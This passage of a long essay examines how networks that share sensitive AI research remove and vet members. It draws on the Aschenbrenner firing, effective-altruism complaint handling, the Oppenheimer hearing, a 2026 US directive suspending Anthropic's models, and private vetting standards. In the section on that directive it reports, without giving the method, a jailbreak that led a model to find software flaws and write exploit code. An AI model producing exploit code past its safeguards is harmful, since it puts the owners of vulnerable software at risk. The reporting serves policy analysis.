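| Form | Who decides | Usual evidence | Is the person told? | Appeal |
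|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet exclusion | Any member, alone | Anything, including rumor | Rarely | None |
| Dismissal | The employer | An internal investigation, often of work files | Yes, though perhaps not all the reasons | A court or tribunal, where the law allows |
| Event ban | The organizer | Complaints, some of them anonymous | Told of the ban, not always of the details | Varies |
| Contract termination | Either party, under the contract's terms | A breach, or nothing if the terms allow it | Yes | Arbitration or a lawsuit |
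| Switched-off account | The company | Usage logs and automated flags | At the next login, if not before | Depends on the company |
| Suspended clearance | A government agency | An investigator's file | Normally gets written reasons before a final revocation | A written reply, then an appeal |

Informal networks mostly remove members by quiet exclusion. A researcher hears something worrying about a colleague and doesn't send them the next draft. This needs no proof and avoids a quarrel. But it can hurt an innocent colleague, who sees fewer drafts and can't tell whether people distrust them or are just busy. A guilty colleague can still get drafts from members who haven't heard the story.

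Ending a contract usually affects a whole organization, so everyone at a supplier may lose access because of one employee.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's document

OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in the spring of 2024. He worked on its superalignment team, which was looking for ways to control AI systems more capable than people. Woo and Palazzolo reported in The Information that OpenAI had fired him and another researcher for allegedly leaking information. It wasn't clear what they were accused of leaking.

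Aschenbrenner soon gave his version to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said he spent a day in 2023 writing down ideas about the safety and security measures OpenAI would need on the way to AGI. He removed a reference to a future computing cluster, then sent the document to three outside researchers for comments, which he says was normal at OpenAI for safety ideas. The document still linked to internal slides, but outsiders couldn't open the link. When he pressed OpenAI to say what was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027–2028 and not setting timelines for preparedness.

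He didn't think the planning date was sensitive. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* reports that OpenAI had said publicly, months before he shared the document, that it wanted to solve alignment in four years.

His defense covers only the date. A four-year goal from mid-2023 points to 2027, so the date was close to public knowledge. But the line also mentioned timelines for preparedness, and if those described OpenAI's own plans, outsiders learned something new. OpenAI may also have objected to staff confirming any internal plan, even one that outsiders could guess.

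The two sides also disagree about why OpenAI chose to fire Aschenbrenner. He had earlier written a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its models or methods. After a serious security incident, he sent the memo to a couple of board members, and the company gave him an official warning for it. He says that when OpenAI fired him, it told him this warning was the reason he was being fired instead of warned again.

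The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024) quotes OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois as saying that the company appreciated his concerns and that they "did not lead to his separation". Al-Sibai's *Former OpenAI Employee Says Company Had Plan to Start AGI Bidding War* reports that OpenAI also said it shared his commitment to safe AGI but disagreed with how he described its work. The two accounts of the memo don't fully contradict each other, since OpenAI could have had no objection to the concerns and still have held it against him that he took them to the board. That distinction would do little to reassure an employee who is unsure whether it is safe to write to the board.

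By Aschenbrenner's account, the investigation began when a lawyer asked him about his views on AGI, whether his team was loyal to the company, and what he had done when the board briefly removed Sam Altman in November 2023. OpenAI then went through his files and found the document, which was more than six months old. The company also accused him of being unforthcoming, because he hadn't at first remembered who had received the document, and of discussing policy with outsiders in a way it didn't like.

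If events happened in that order, nobody had traced a leak to him before the search. If half of a company's staff have shared at least one document that breaks a strict reading of the rules, searching a randomly chosen employee's files will find grounds for dismissal half the time. The outcome then depends heavily on whom managers search. OpenAI's public replies were brief, and outsiders can't tell whether something else prompted the investigation.

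OpenAI offered him equity worth close to $1 million if he signed an agreement, and he refused. Such a payment gives a departing member a reason to keep secrets after the threat of expulsion is gone. It can also buy silence about the company's mistakes. Patel remarked that someone who had signed presumably couldn't have given the interview. That May, OpenAI released most former employees from their promises not to criticize it.

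The dismissal did little damage to Aschenbrenner's standing. According to Fortune (2025), two months later he published a manifesto about the future of AI that went viral, and he turned its argument into a hedge fund's investment thesis. Anyone who believed that OpenAI had fired him for raising the alarm had no reason to trust him less. Other networks will treat a dismissal as a warning only if they believe the employer's reasons.

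### Complaints in effective altruism

The effective-altruist community has something closer to a disciplinary office: the community health team at the Centre for Effective Altruism, which handles complaints about harassment, dishonesty and other harm between people. The centre's *What does “community health” mean?* says the team can talk to the person accused, bar them from the centre's events, and inform other groups or organizations. Julia Wise, who has done this work for about a decade, has estimated the number of complaints at roughly 20 a year.

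The team published anonymous summaries of its cases from about a year around 2021, 19 by its count. It barred two people from at least one conference each, and the moderators of a Facebook group removed a third. Several cases ended without action because Wise decided the behavior wasn't abusive. Many others ended in a conversation, an apology or advice to a local organizer.

In one of these cases, a funder had heard a vague report of misconduct by someone in its field. Wise traced the report to its source and found the problem was less serious than it suggested. With permission, she told the funder what had happened. In a network that relies on quiet exclusion, nobody has the job of checking and correcting such reports.

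How much the accused person learns depends largely on the complainant. Under the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Community health team confidentiality policy* (2024), the team generally follows complainants' wishes, with exceptions for legal duties and serious danger. The team had used the danger exception once since 2015. In a composite case that Wise published, several people complained about a man, but none wanted him to know who they were. She barred him from the centre's events and told him only that she had heard multiple concerns.

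One critic replied that a community which acts on accusations hidden from the accused will repeat the harms that led courts to develop due process. A man whom the team had banned for a year wrote that he had tried hard to change his behavior but had no idea what the last complaints were about, and that he heard rumors about himself that he couldn't challenge. Withholding the details protects complainants but makes it harder for the accused to stop doing what upset them.

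Wise accepts that such restrictions are unfair if the concerns turn out to be false, and tries to limit the damage by keeping them private. But she argues that breaking complainants' confidence would leave the community worse off in the long run, because fewer people would report problems. Some members think she has been too slow to act, and others that she has been too ready to exclude people on limited evidence.

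Another criticism is that the team influences funding. Wise wrote in a 2021 email that funders sometimes asked for her impressions of applicants, and that it was hard to keep complaints separate from what funders heard. She later added that she didn't remember basing any such impression on what applicants had told her about themselves. Even so, someone who made another conference guest uncomfortable might worry about losing a grant without learning why.

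### The ban on Owen Cotton-Barratt

The best-documented ban followed Owen Cotton-Barratt's resignation from a board of Effective Ventures (EV) in February 2023, after reports of sexual misconduct. The charity's two boards hired a law firm to investigate. In 2024 EV announced that he had on multiple occasions expressed sexual or romantic interest in younger, less influential women, and that several had been upset.

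The boards banned Cotton-Barratt from EV's events, jobs and shared offices for two years from his resignation. He would have to complete training before returning, and even then would need the boards' permission to attend overnight events or join a shared office. He called his actions wrong and harmful and accepted the restrictions.

He was treated much more openly than Steve, with published findings, an end date and a way back. He saw a draft of the announcement and published a response to the individual findings. But the boards shared the full report only with their lawyers, to protect the women's identities. Some readers thought two years was a long time, and others thought defending him would discourage women from speaking up.

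The boards also criticized the community health team. Wise was Cotton-Barratt's friend, but no formal rule required her to hand the case to a colleague. She told the full boards about his conduct only after a TIME article had described him without naming him. Wise apologized and wrote that she should have asked the women for permission to consult a colleague. In a more recent difficult case, two caseworkers wrote down their proposals separately before comparing them. The team's policy is now to try to reassign complaints about a caseworker's close friends, housemates or partners.

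Complainants may need an appeal as much as the accused do. In 2026 a former employee of the centre wrote that outside lawyers had found that a colleague had harassed her. The centre kept him on and told the two to avoid each other, although they worked in the same office. She resigned and appealed to the board. A second investigator found that the conduct was sexual harassment under UK law, and the colleague left. The centre's chief executive apologized publicly for serious mistakes. The former employee couldn't tell whether her appeal or her stated plan to write about the case had changed the outcome.

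### Does a ban stop people sharing research?

Neither the published cases from 2021 nor the complaints about Cotton-Barratt involved leaked research. The bans were meant to protect people at events and don't restrict private correspondence. Cotton-Barratt could still post on the EA Forum and enter EV's shared offices for a meeting if a member invited him. When the team can't discuss a complaint with the accused person, it may recommend against hiring them as a community organizer, but usually not against giving them a writing or research job.

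This is reasonable if the complaint is about harassment at parties, but it means a gatekeeper may learn nothing about someone's discretion from a ban. Someone who leaks drafts but treats people well at conferences would probably never come to the team's attention. Because the team tries to keep restrictions private, the people who send Steve their drafts may not know he is banned.

The team has even less reach outside effective altruism. In 2023 it was considering more work in AI safety. In the discussion under the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Community Health & Special Projects*, a reader asked what the team could do about a problematic person with no connection to the movement. A team member agreed that it would have less power to do things like bar people from events, but thought some people would still value its advice.

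A conference ban can still reduce sharing indirectly, because researchers meet future collaborators at conferences. This affects newcomers more than established researchers, who hold the most secrets but already know whom to email.

### The Oppenheimer hearing

A much more formal procedure can also go wrong. J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs and later advised the US Atomic Energy Commission. In November 1953 William Borden, a former congressional staff director, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. The next month the commission suspended Oppenheimer's clearance and sent him written charges. Most concerned his ties to Communist friends, relatives and causes, and the commission already had much of this information on file when it cleared him in 1947. Another concerned his opposition to a rapid program to build the hydrogen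 bomb.

Oppenheimer had far more formal protection than Steve or Aschenbrenner. He had lawyers and could call witnesses, and his hearing before a three-member board lasted more than three weeks in April and May 1954. The commission would make the final decision.

In practice the two sides were badly matched. The commission's lawyer, Roger Robb, had access to classified files. Oppenheimer's lawyers had no clearance, so they couldn't read them and had to leave the room during some of the testimony. The board had spent days reviewing the FBI's material before the hearing began. The FBI also listened in on Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers and reported on them to the commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, who wanted Oppenheimer removed.

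The most damaging evidence was a lie Oppenheimer had told security officers during the war. A friend, Haakon Chevalier, had mentioned a way to pass information to the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer refused, but he waited months to report the conversation and then gave a false account of it. Robb questioned him about this using a transcript of a secretly recorded 1943 interview, which Oppenheimer's lawyers hadn't seen in advance.

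The board voted two to one against restoring Oppenheimer's clearance, even though it found him loyal and unusually good at keeping secrets. The commission agreed by four to one on June 29, citing defects in his character and his associations. Before that vote, the commission's general manager had sent it a recommendation that Oppenheimer's lawyers had no chance to answer.

The Atomic Energy Commission revoked J. Robert Oppenheimer's clearance the day before his consulting contract was due to expire. It could have kept new secrets from him by letting the contract lapse, and revoking his clearance did not make him forget the ones he already knew.

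Oppenheimer died in 1967. In December 2022 the US energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, vacated the decision. She found that the process had been unfair and had broken the commission's own rules, but she didn't decide whether he should have kept his clearance.

The rules for ordinary cases improved much sooner. William Greene, an engineer who helped run a defense contractor, lost his clearance and then his job because of statements from informants he couldn't question. In 1959 the Supreme Court ruled that neither Congress nor the president had authorized such a procedure. US agencies can still suspend access immediately, but before a final revocation they normally have to give written reasons, let the person reply with a lawyer's help, and allow an appeal. They can withhold evidence if disclosing it would harm national security, so lawyers can still face part of the problem that Oppenheimer's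 did.

### Withdrawal at a company's discretion

AI companies that vet outsiders promise much less. Anthropic can review, narrow or withdraw access to its Cyber Verification Program at any time, "in our sole discretion", if it sees activity that violates its policies. This wording gives some protection to members who follow the policies, but Anthropic decides whether a violation occurred. The program's help page gives one ground for removal, using the program to serve customers without separate approval, but doesn't mention notice or an appeal for members who lose access.

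Another of Anthropic's rules is less burdensome. In the two upper tiers, an organization using the company's developer console loses access in every workspace if it exceeds its user limit, and regains access once it is back within the limit. Administrators count toward the limit, so a firm could exceed it just by appointing one. But the firm can see the problem and fix it without having to convince anyone that it is honest.

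A company has good reason to keep wide discretion over who can use its tool. An intruder with a powerful model could do serious damage in hours, so giving two weeks' notice would be dangerous, and the company can restore an account after a mistake. However, a testing firm may lose clients before anyone answers its emails, and companies do make mistakes, as OpenAI's removal of individual accounts after a fault in its verification process shows. Cutting off access immediately, then explaining why and reviewing the decision within days, would preserve most of the security benefit. An outside order can complicate a promise to do this, as a US directive did for Anthropic in June 2026.

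### What a fair procedure needs

To trace a leak, a network first needs a list of who knows what, such as Conjecture's access documents. Suppose two findings leak from a network of 30 people. Twelve members knew the first and nine knew the second, but only two knew both. If the same member leaked both findings, the list narrows the suspects from 30 to two. Without a list, members are likely to suspect whoever they already dislike. The list can mislead if a member told a partner or if there were two leakers, so it can guide an investigation but can't prove guilt.

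The network still doesn't know which of the two suspects leaked. Expelling one at random would be wrong half the time, and expelling both would punish an innocent person if only one leaked. Withholding new secrets from both for two weeks does much less harm. A network can therefore act on weak evidence if the measure is short and reversible, but should require much stronger evidence for a lasting one.

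A trust network needs to state its grounds for removal in advance. If OpenAI had labeled Aschenbrenner's document, or listed which plans staff could mention to outsiders, there would have been less to argue about when it fired him. The rules should distinguish a deliberate leak from carelessness and from an honest disagreement about what is sensitive. They should also say that reporting a danger to the board isn't a leak, or members will suspect that the network punishes critics. Once a case begins, the accusers shouldn't be able to add new grounds without giving the member a chance to answer them.

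Notice of the accusation has to be specific enough for the member to answer, but disclosing those details can compromise security. If the network identified a leaker by giving each reader a slightly different text, showing the evidence would reveal the method. Leak cases are easier than harassment cases in one way, because the evidence may be a forwarded file or a server log rather than the testimony of a frightened witness. When the network must hide something from the accused, someone outside the dispute should examine it on the accused's behalf.

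The people who hear an appeal shouldn't be the ones who made the first decision, and they must be able to see the evidence, which Oppenheimer's lawyers could not. Impartial reviewers are hard to find in a small network, where everyone has friends or rivals. Two networks could hear each other's appeals, but an outsider might then have to learn about the sensitive research. Often that won't be necessary, because a reviewer can check whether a document had a label and who sent it without understanding the method it describes.

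An end date or a route back, like the one EV set, also gives removed members a reason not to leak the secrets they already know. Someone who may be readmitted in two years could lose that chance by leaking them.

Finally, the network has to warn other members, who may otherwise keep sharing with the person. A false accusation can ruin a career and may be defamatory. Many legal systems give some protection to honest warnings between people with a shared interest in the subject, but the details vary by country. The safest message contains only facts that the network can prove. "We stopped sharing drafts with her on May 3 because she forwarded one marked secret; she says she didn't see the marking" is much easier to defend than "she leaks". The coordinator can give the same statement to anyone who asks before sharing something with her, and should record who received it in order to send them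 a correction if she wins her appeal.

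## Whether formal vetting could replace social trust

A network that has to investigate its own leaks, hear appeals and word every warning carefully might prefer to hand the whole job to professionals. Governments already employ investigators for this purpose, and an official decision is easier to defend than a friend's opinion. The argument for replacing social trust with formal vetting has four premises:

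1. Formal vetting catches untrustworthy people better than acquaintances do.
2. It can reach the people whose work matters.
3. Somebody has the authority to require it.
4. The body that does the vetting wants to prevent the same harm as the network.

If all four are true, a gatekeeper can check only whether a newcomer has passed vetting, instead of asking friends about them. If any of them is false, formal vetting may still be useful, but the network will need another way to judge at least some of its members.

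### Would investigators catch more leakers?

Investigators can read court files and credit records that friends never see, and they have no friendship to protect. Known spies are also very rare among Americans with security clearances, although nobody can tell how much of that is due to the investigations. No comparable figure exists for researchers admitted on a friend's recommendation, so the two methods can't be compared directly.

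The two methods also tend to find different problems. An investigator may learn that a candidate has hidden an $80,000 debt, while an officemate may know that he explains unpublished work to anyone who looks interested. In the invented pool of 1,000 candidates, suppose that 8 of the 20 leakers would leak because of outside pressure or a hidden loyalty, and the other 12 because they are careless or think the material should be public. Formal checks stop 6 of the first group but only 1 of the second, and turn away 5% of sound candidates. Colleagues stop 2 of the first group and 8 of the second, and turn away 10% of sound candidates.

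| Who decides | Leakers admitted, of 20 | Sound candidates refused, of 980 |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators alone | 13 | 49 |
| Colleagues alone | 10 | 98 |
| Both must approve, independently | about 5 | 142 |

On these numbers, replacing colleagues with investigators would let in three more leakers, while using both would let in half as many as using colleagues alone. Investigators would do better if most leaks came from bribery or blackmail, which is more plausible for a company guarding models that foreign states want to steal than for an alignment team worried about leaks in social conversation.

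Investigators can interview the officemate, as they do for higher clearances, but the process then depends on colleagues' judgment again. Having a professional ask the questions is better than asking one friend, because the investigator can choose whom to interview. The investigator still needs colleagues who know the candidate well and are willing to be frank.

### The directive of June 12, 2026

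US security clearances normally require citizenship as well as an investigation. In June 2026 the US government applied a much cruder nationality rule to two AI models.

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public and Mythos 5 to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks and Mythos 5 has fewer. Three days later, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received an export control order that barred every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

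Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it would need a license to give any foreign national access, and threatened criminal and civil penalties (*Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Some early partners, including the industrial cybersecurity firm Dragos, kept the older Mythos Preview. Constantin observed that this was a result of the export rule rather than merit.

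Lutnick did not explain the danger in his letter, but he cited laws meant to keep civilian technology from foreign military intelligence services. Officials worried about misuse by such services in China and Russia, according to the Reuters reporters Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman. The immediate cause was a jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The administration thought Anthropic had not responded seriously when Amazon raised the problem, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* gives a different reason, the fear that a group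 linked to China had gained access to Mythos.

Anthropic replied that every other model it tested, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration. The company had a commercial reason to play the finding down, but outsiders agreed with it. The security expert Alex Stamos reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks beyond those of other public models, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). More than a hundred technology and security executives asked the government to lift the ban, arguing that it took the best models away from defenders (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*). None of them could rule out that officials had other intelligence.

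Access came back in stages.

| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | Anthropic's foreign staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 12 | Off for everyone | Off for everyone | Barred from both |
| June 26 | Still off | Back for approved US organizations, including their foreign employees | Allowed to use Mythos 5 |
| June 30 | Controls lifted | Controls lifted | Free of the restriction on both |
| July 1 | Back for users worldwide | Back for a set of US organizations, with talks on adding more | No change |

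The June 26 list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change it at any time. For four days, Anthropic's foreign employees could therefore use the version with fewer safeguards but not the one the company had built for the public. Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic added a filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

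### What nationality tells a gatekeeper

The government didn't vet individuals under the June order, so it treated a foreign engineer who had helped build Mythos 5 the same as any other foreign national. When it relaxed the order, it gave foreign employees access because they worked for a listed organization. Officials were therefore judging people by their employer, much as informal networks do.

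The order also did little to protect research, because foreign staff who knew how Anthropic had trained the models still had that knowledge on June 13. The AI critic Gary Marcus warned that the order would probably convince many Chinese-born researchers at American laboratories to return to China (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Those who left would take their knowledge to one of the countries the government was worried about.

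Even a simple nationality rule was hard to apply. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised customers to find out which foreign employees and contractors could reach the models indirectly, for example through a sales platform or coding tool that sent requests to them automatically (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). A defender of the rule could still say that nationality is quick to ask about, and that officials with a few days to act can't interview thousands of people.

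Nationality is also a poor measure of whether somebody could put pressure on a candidate, which is what worries investigators. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 candidates are foreign nationals and 12 of them would leak. Barring all 400 would exclude 388 sound candidates, or about 32 for each leaker stopped. Now suppose 60 of the 400 have close relatives whom a hostile government could threaten, and these 60 include 8 of the 12 leakers. Barring only the 60 would exclude 52 sound candidates, or between six and seven for each leaker stopped. A careful interviewer could improve on this by clearing some of the 60, and would also ask citizens about their relatives.

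### Authority without a statute

Some clever people will refuse to fill in a long questionnaire about their debts and relatives unless they are compelled to. The June order is a weak precedent for compelling them. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called the government's legal theory novel. The Commerce Department had consistently held that remote use of cloud software was not an export, and industry relied on three advisory opinions it issued between 2009 and 2014. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

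A written training method might be easier to control than a conversation with a model. US export law defines technology to include information needed to develop, produce or use an item, and a person who emails a method abroad is sending information. But officials can't restrict a method they have never heard of, and a network that keeps its findings secret usually keeps them from officials too. The security researcher Peter Girnus, whom Kahn quotes, noted that earlier attempts to limit exports of software, such as strong encryption in the 1990s, generally failed.

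A network can require members to be vetted without a statute, but it can't get police records that the law keeps confidential. Lying on its questionnaire would usually be a breach of contract rather than a federal crime. Researchers who dislike the questions can also share their work elsewhere or publish it.

### The government's list of early users

Without clear legal authority, the US government has also influenced who gets new models. Under an executive order of June 2, developers can choose to give the government access to a powerful new model for up to 30 days before its release. Officials may then select "trusted partners" to get early access too (WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The threshold for which models qualify is classified, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI.

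OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 Sol openly that month. At the government's request, it first released the model to about 20 approved customers on June 26, without naming them. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it shared customers' names with the government and received feedback. It also said publicly that such a process shouldn't become the long-term default. Sam Altman had already told employees this in a memo, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The government approved a broad launch on July 8.

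On July 17 CNBC reported that the Trump administration was now dictating which companies could use the newest models, a decision that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. One source told CNBC that future releases would need explicit government approval of each partner. Another said that Gold Eagle, a new federal clearinghouse for software flaws, would put the White House in charge of these decisions. A White House official denied that the government approves releases, saying that contacts with government experts are voluntary and that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies" (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026).

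The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The administration may have no formal power to approve a customer list, but a company that has just seen a rival switch off its best product will treat a request as an instruction. The Center for American Progress, a liberal advocacy group, makes this point about OpenAI's decision to limit GPT-5.6. But OpenAI was already working with the government before the Anthropic order, so fear can't fully explain the decision.

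The criteria are still unclear. The administration finished its testing framework in August but had not released it by September 10 (CBS News, 2026). A coalition from the left and right asked for it to be published, and open-source developers had largely missed the chance to see it in advance (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* called membership in the trusted-partner program one of the most sought-after in corporate America and described outsiders' confusion about it. According to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, the framework was still secret by mid-October, and it was unclear which models it covered or whether companies could share those models with foreign governments.

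A company that doesn't know the criteria can't correct a mistake or show that it has improved. An alignment network that relied on the list wouldn't know the criteria either. It would learn that officials had approved a bank, but not whether they had considered the bank's security, importance or politics.

### Whose harm is the vetting meant to prevent?

Clearer law could settle who has authority, but a government would still vet people for its own purposes. When the controls on Fable 5 ended, Lutnick wrote on X that officials had spent the two weeks ensuring the model's "alignment" with US interests. A network worried about reckless AI development anywhere may want to admit a British researcher the US government has no reason to favor, and to withhold a training method from an American company the government would like to help.

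This difference has already affected safety testing. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic had the UK AI Security Institute test its safeguards. In September the White House asked for a US review before the institute tested new OpenAI and Anthropic models, "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The institute's testers have the skills to find dangers in new models, so a safety network would want them to start early.

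Political quarrels can also affect who gets access. The administration had been in dispute with Anthropic since the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, complained that appointees were deciding access company by company: "No law. No process. No oversight" (AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026). The Center for American Progress said the system amounted to licensing and pointed to the president's history of retaliating against opponents. Both critics are political opponents of the administration, but they are right that a secret list makes it hard to show that politics played no part.

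Governments share some of a safety network's aims, and they may know which firms foreign spies have penetrated. Voters can also remove a government, but not a network's coordinator. Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser who criticized the order, speculated that some people worried about extinction might welcome it because it could slow AI down.

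A published law that required written reasons for vetting decisions and allowed appeals would resolve most complaints about procedure. But a national government would still take nationality into account, so a network with members in several countries would have to judge some of them itself.

### A private substitute for clearance

If governments can't or won't vet the right people, AI companies could try to build their own vetting systems. The most detailed public plan is the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from a nonprofit task force. Security Level 5 (SL5) means protection that could plausibly stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. It covers both AI models and research that could help an adversary build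 comparable systems.

Companies would put every job into one of five sensitivity levels according to the access it gives. All employees would complete a "Private SF-86", a disclosure form based on the government's questionnaire. Companies would check the answers against sources that private employers can lawfully use and, for the top two levels, would also interview the employee and references. They would screen people again every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

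Obligations also increase with access. People at the third level would report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. At the fourth, they would also give notice of travel, and at the fifth, they would accept restrictions after leaving the company. Only fifth-level staff could enter the most protected areas without an escort, and they would always have to go in pairs. The most important operations on a model would need two people's approval.

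The two-person rule works well against a lone thief. If each person has a 1% yearly chance of helping a thief, and their choices are independent, the chance that both members of a pair would help is one in 10,000. But an attacker with $1 billion can try to bribe both, or look for a pair who share a grievance. The rule also protects a model much better than an idea, because two people in a locked room can stop each other from copying a file but not from remembering a method.

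Thiergart and colleagues describe their scheme as the strongest feasible private approximation of a clearance, but they regard private vetting as "inherently limited" against such attackers. Companies may need classified contracts, information from the government or new legal powers. The task force hasn't settled how to screen non-US citizens to an equal standard, or how much monitoring is feasible under privacy laws in California and Illinois. These open questions affect many of the people a network would most like to check. The task force also doubts that a company certifying its own secure buildings can give meaningful assurance.

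The draft thanks security chiefs from OpenAI and Anthropic for their help, but this doesn't mean that either company has adopted it. The companies have said more publicly about checking outsiders than about clearing their own staff. OpenAI screens its embedded evaluators, and Anthropic asks firms in its upper verification tiers to attest to background checks. After the June dispute, Anthropic promised the government early access to models, threat reports, joint research teams and work on a common industry standard. None of these promises mentions background checks or clearances for its own employees, though joint work with national security agencies may require some.

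### A mixed design

A network can give each question to whoever is best placed to answer it.

| Question | Who answers it | What the network receives |
|---|---|---|
| Who is this person, and who pays them? | An outside screening firm | Confirmed identity, employer and funders |
| Could somebody put pressure on them? | The same firm, after an interview | "No concern", or a concern the candidate has seen and answered |
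| Do they keep confidences and recognize dangerous findings? | Two colleagues who have worked with them separately | Written examples, which neither colleague shows the other beforehand |
| What do they need for their work? | The network's coordinator | A list of specific findings, with a date for review |

The screening firm keeps the private details and deletes them after a fixed time, because a file on the debts, illnesses and foreign relatives of everyone who handles dangerous AI research would be worth stealing. Colleagues shouldn't see the file, partly because it would influence their own assessments.

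A network could respond to a bad answer on one question by limiting a candidate's access instead of refusing them. A researcher whose parents live under a hostile government might work on one part of a method without seeing the part that makes it useful. Somebody who is honest but talkative might review public drafts. Limiting access also reduces the harm that members can do. In the example above, about five leakers passed both checks. If each sees only a fifth of the network's findings, together they could expose at most as much as one leaker who saw everything, and less if some of them see the same findings. Each would also have less to sell, so the threat of expulsion would be more likely to deter them.

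The design takes money and time, and it turns away more sound candidates than either check alone. Most drafts don't justify it, so a network could keep asking friends about ordinary work and reserve the full procedure for findings that would do serious damage. The coordinator also becomes powerful, as Conjecture's coordinator was. The network should therefore choose a coordinator whose employer doesn't train frontier models, and let someone from another network inspect the records once a year.

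### One finding from Montevideo

Lucía Ferrer, a hypothetical researcher, works alone in Montevideo. She finds a change to the training process that halves the computing power a small model needs to reach the same performance. She doesn't want to publish it, has no close contacts in the field and wants someone to tell her whether it works on larger models.

If a US clearance were the only way in, the network would have to refuse a researcher who knows a possibly dangerous method but has neither US citizenship nor an agency to sponsor her. Refusing her would protect nothing, because she already knows the method. She would have nobody competent to consult about it, and might eventually post it online to get an answer.

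Under the mixed design, Ferrer writes to the coordinator that she has an efficiency result she would rather not publish, and leaves out the details. She is about to trust the network more than it is trusting her, so the coordinator sends her the network's rules, the names of its funders and of two possible readers, and the readers' employers and financial interests. Neither reader works for a company that trains frontier models.

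The screening firm confirms her identity by video and asks about her income. It learns that she does contract work for a cloud computing company, and that her contract may give the company rights to anything she invents. A friend probably wouldn't have thought to ask. The network's lawyer needs to read the contract before anyone else reads the finding.

Ferrer then explains the method to one reader, who listens, tests it and tells her nothing about the network's other work. This limits the damage if she is an impostor trying to learn what the network knows. If the saving shrinks from 50% on the small model to 3% on a larger one, the reader tells her so and she can publish a harmless paper. If it stays near 50%, the coordinator opens a list with two names, hers and the reader's. The three agree to review in six months whether to keep the method secret, because somebody else may discover it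 by then.

She still has no colleagues to vouch for her, so she spends two months on a harmless project with two members. Each member writes a separate account of how she handled unfinished results and disagreements. If both accounts are favorable, she may read the one or two secret findings that relate to her own, but not the rest.

The reader's nationality may now cause trouble. If the reader works in the United States and an order like June's covers the method, Ferrer could send her finding in, but the reader might need a license to send back an improved version. The network can reduce this risk by choosing a reader in another country, though that country may also have export rules.

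A patient impostor could pass all these checks, and Ferrer can leave at any stage and publish. The only things that might stop her are her conscience, the terms she has signed, and the prospect of having someone to work with.
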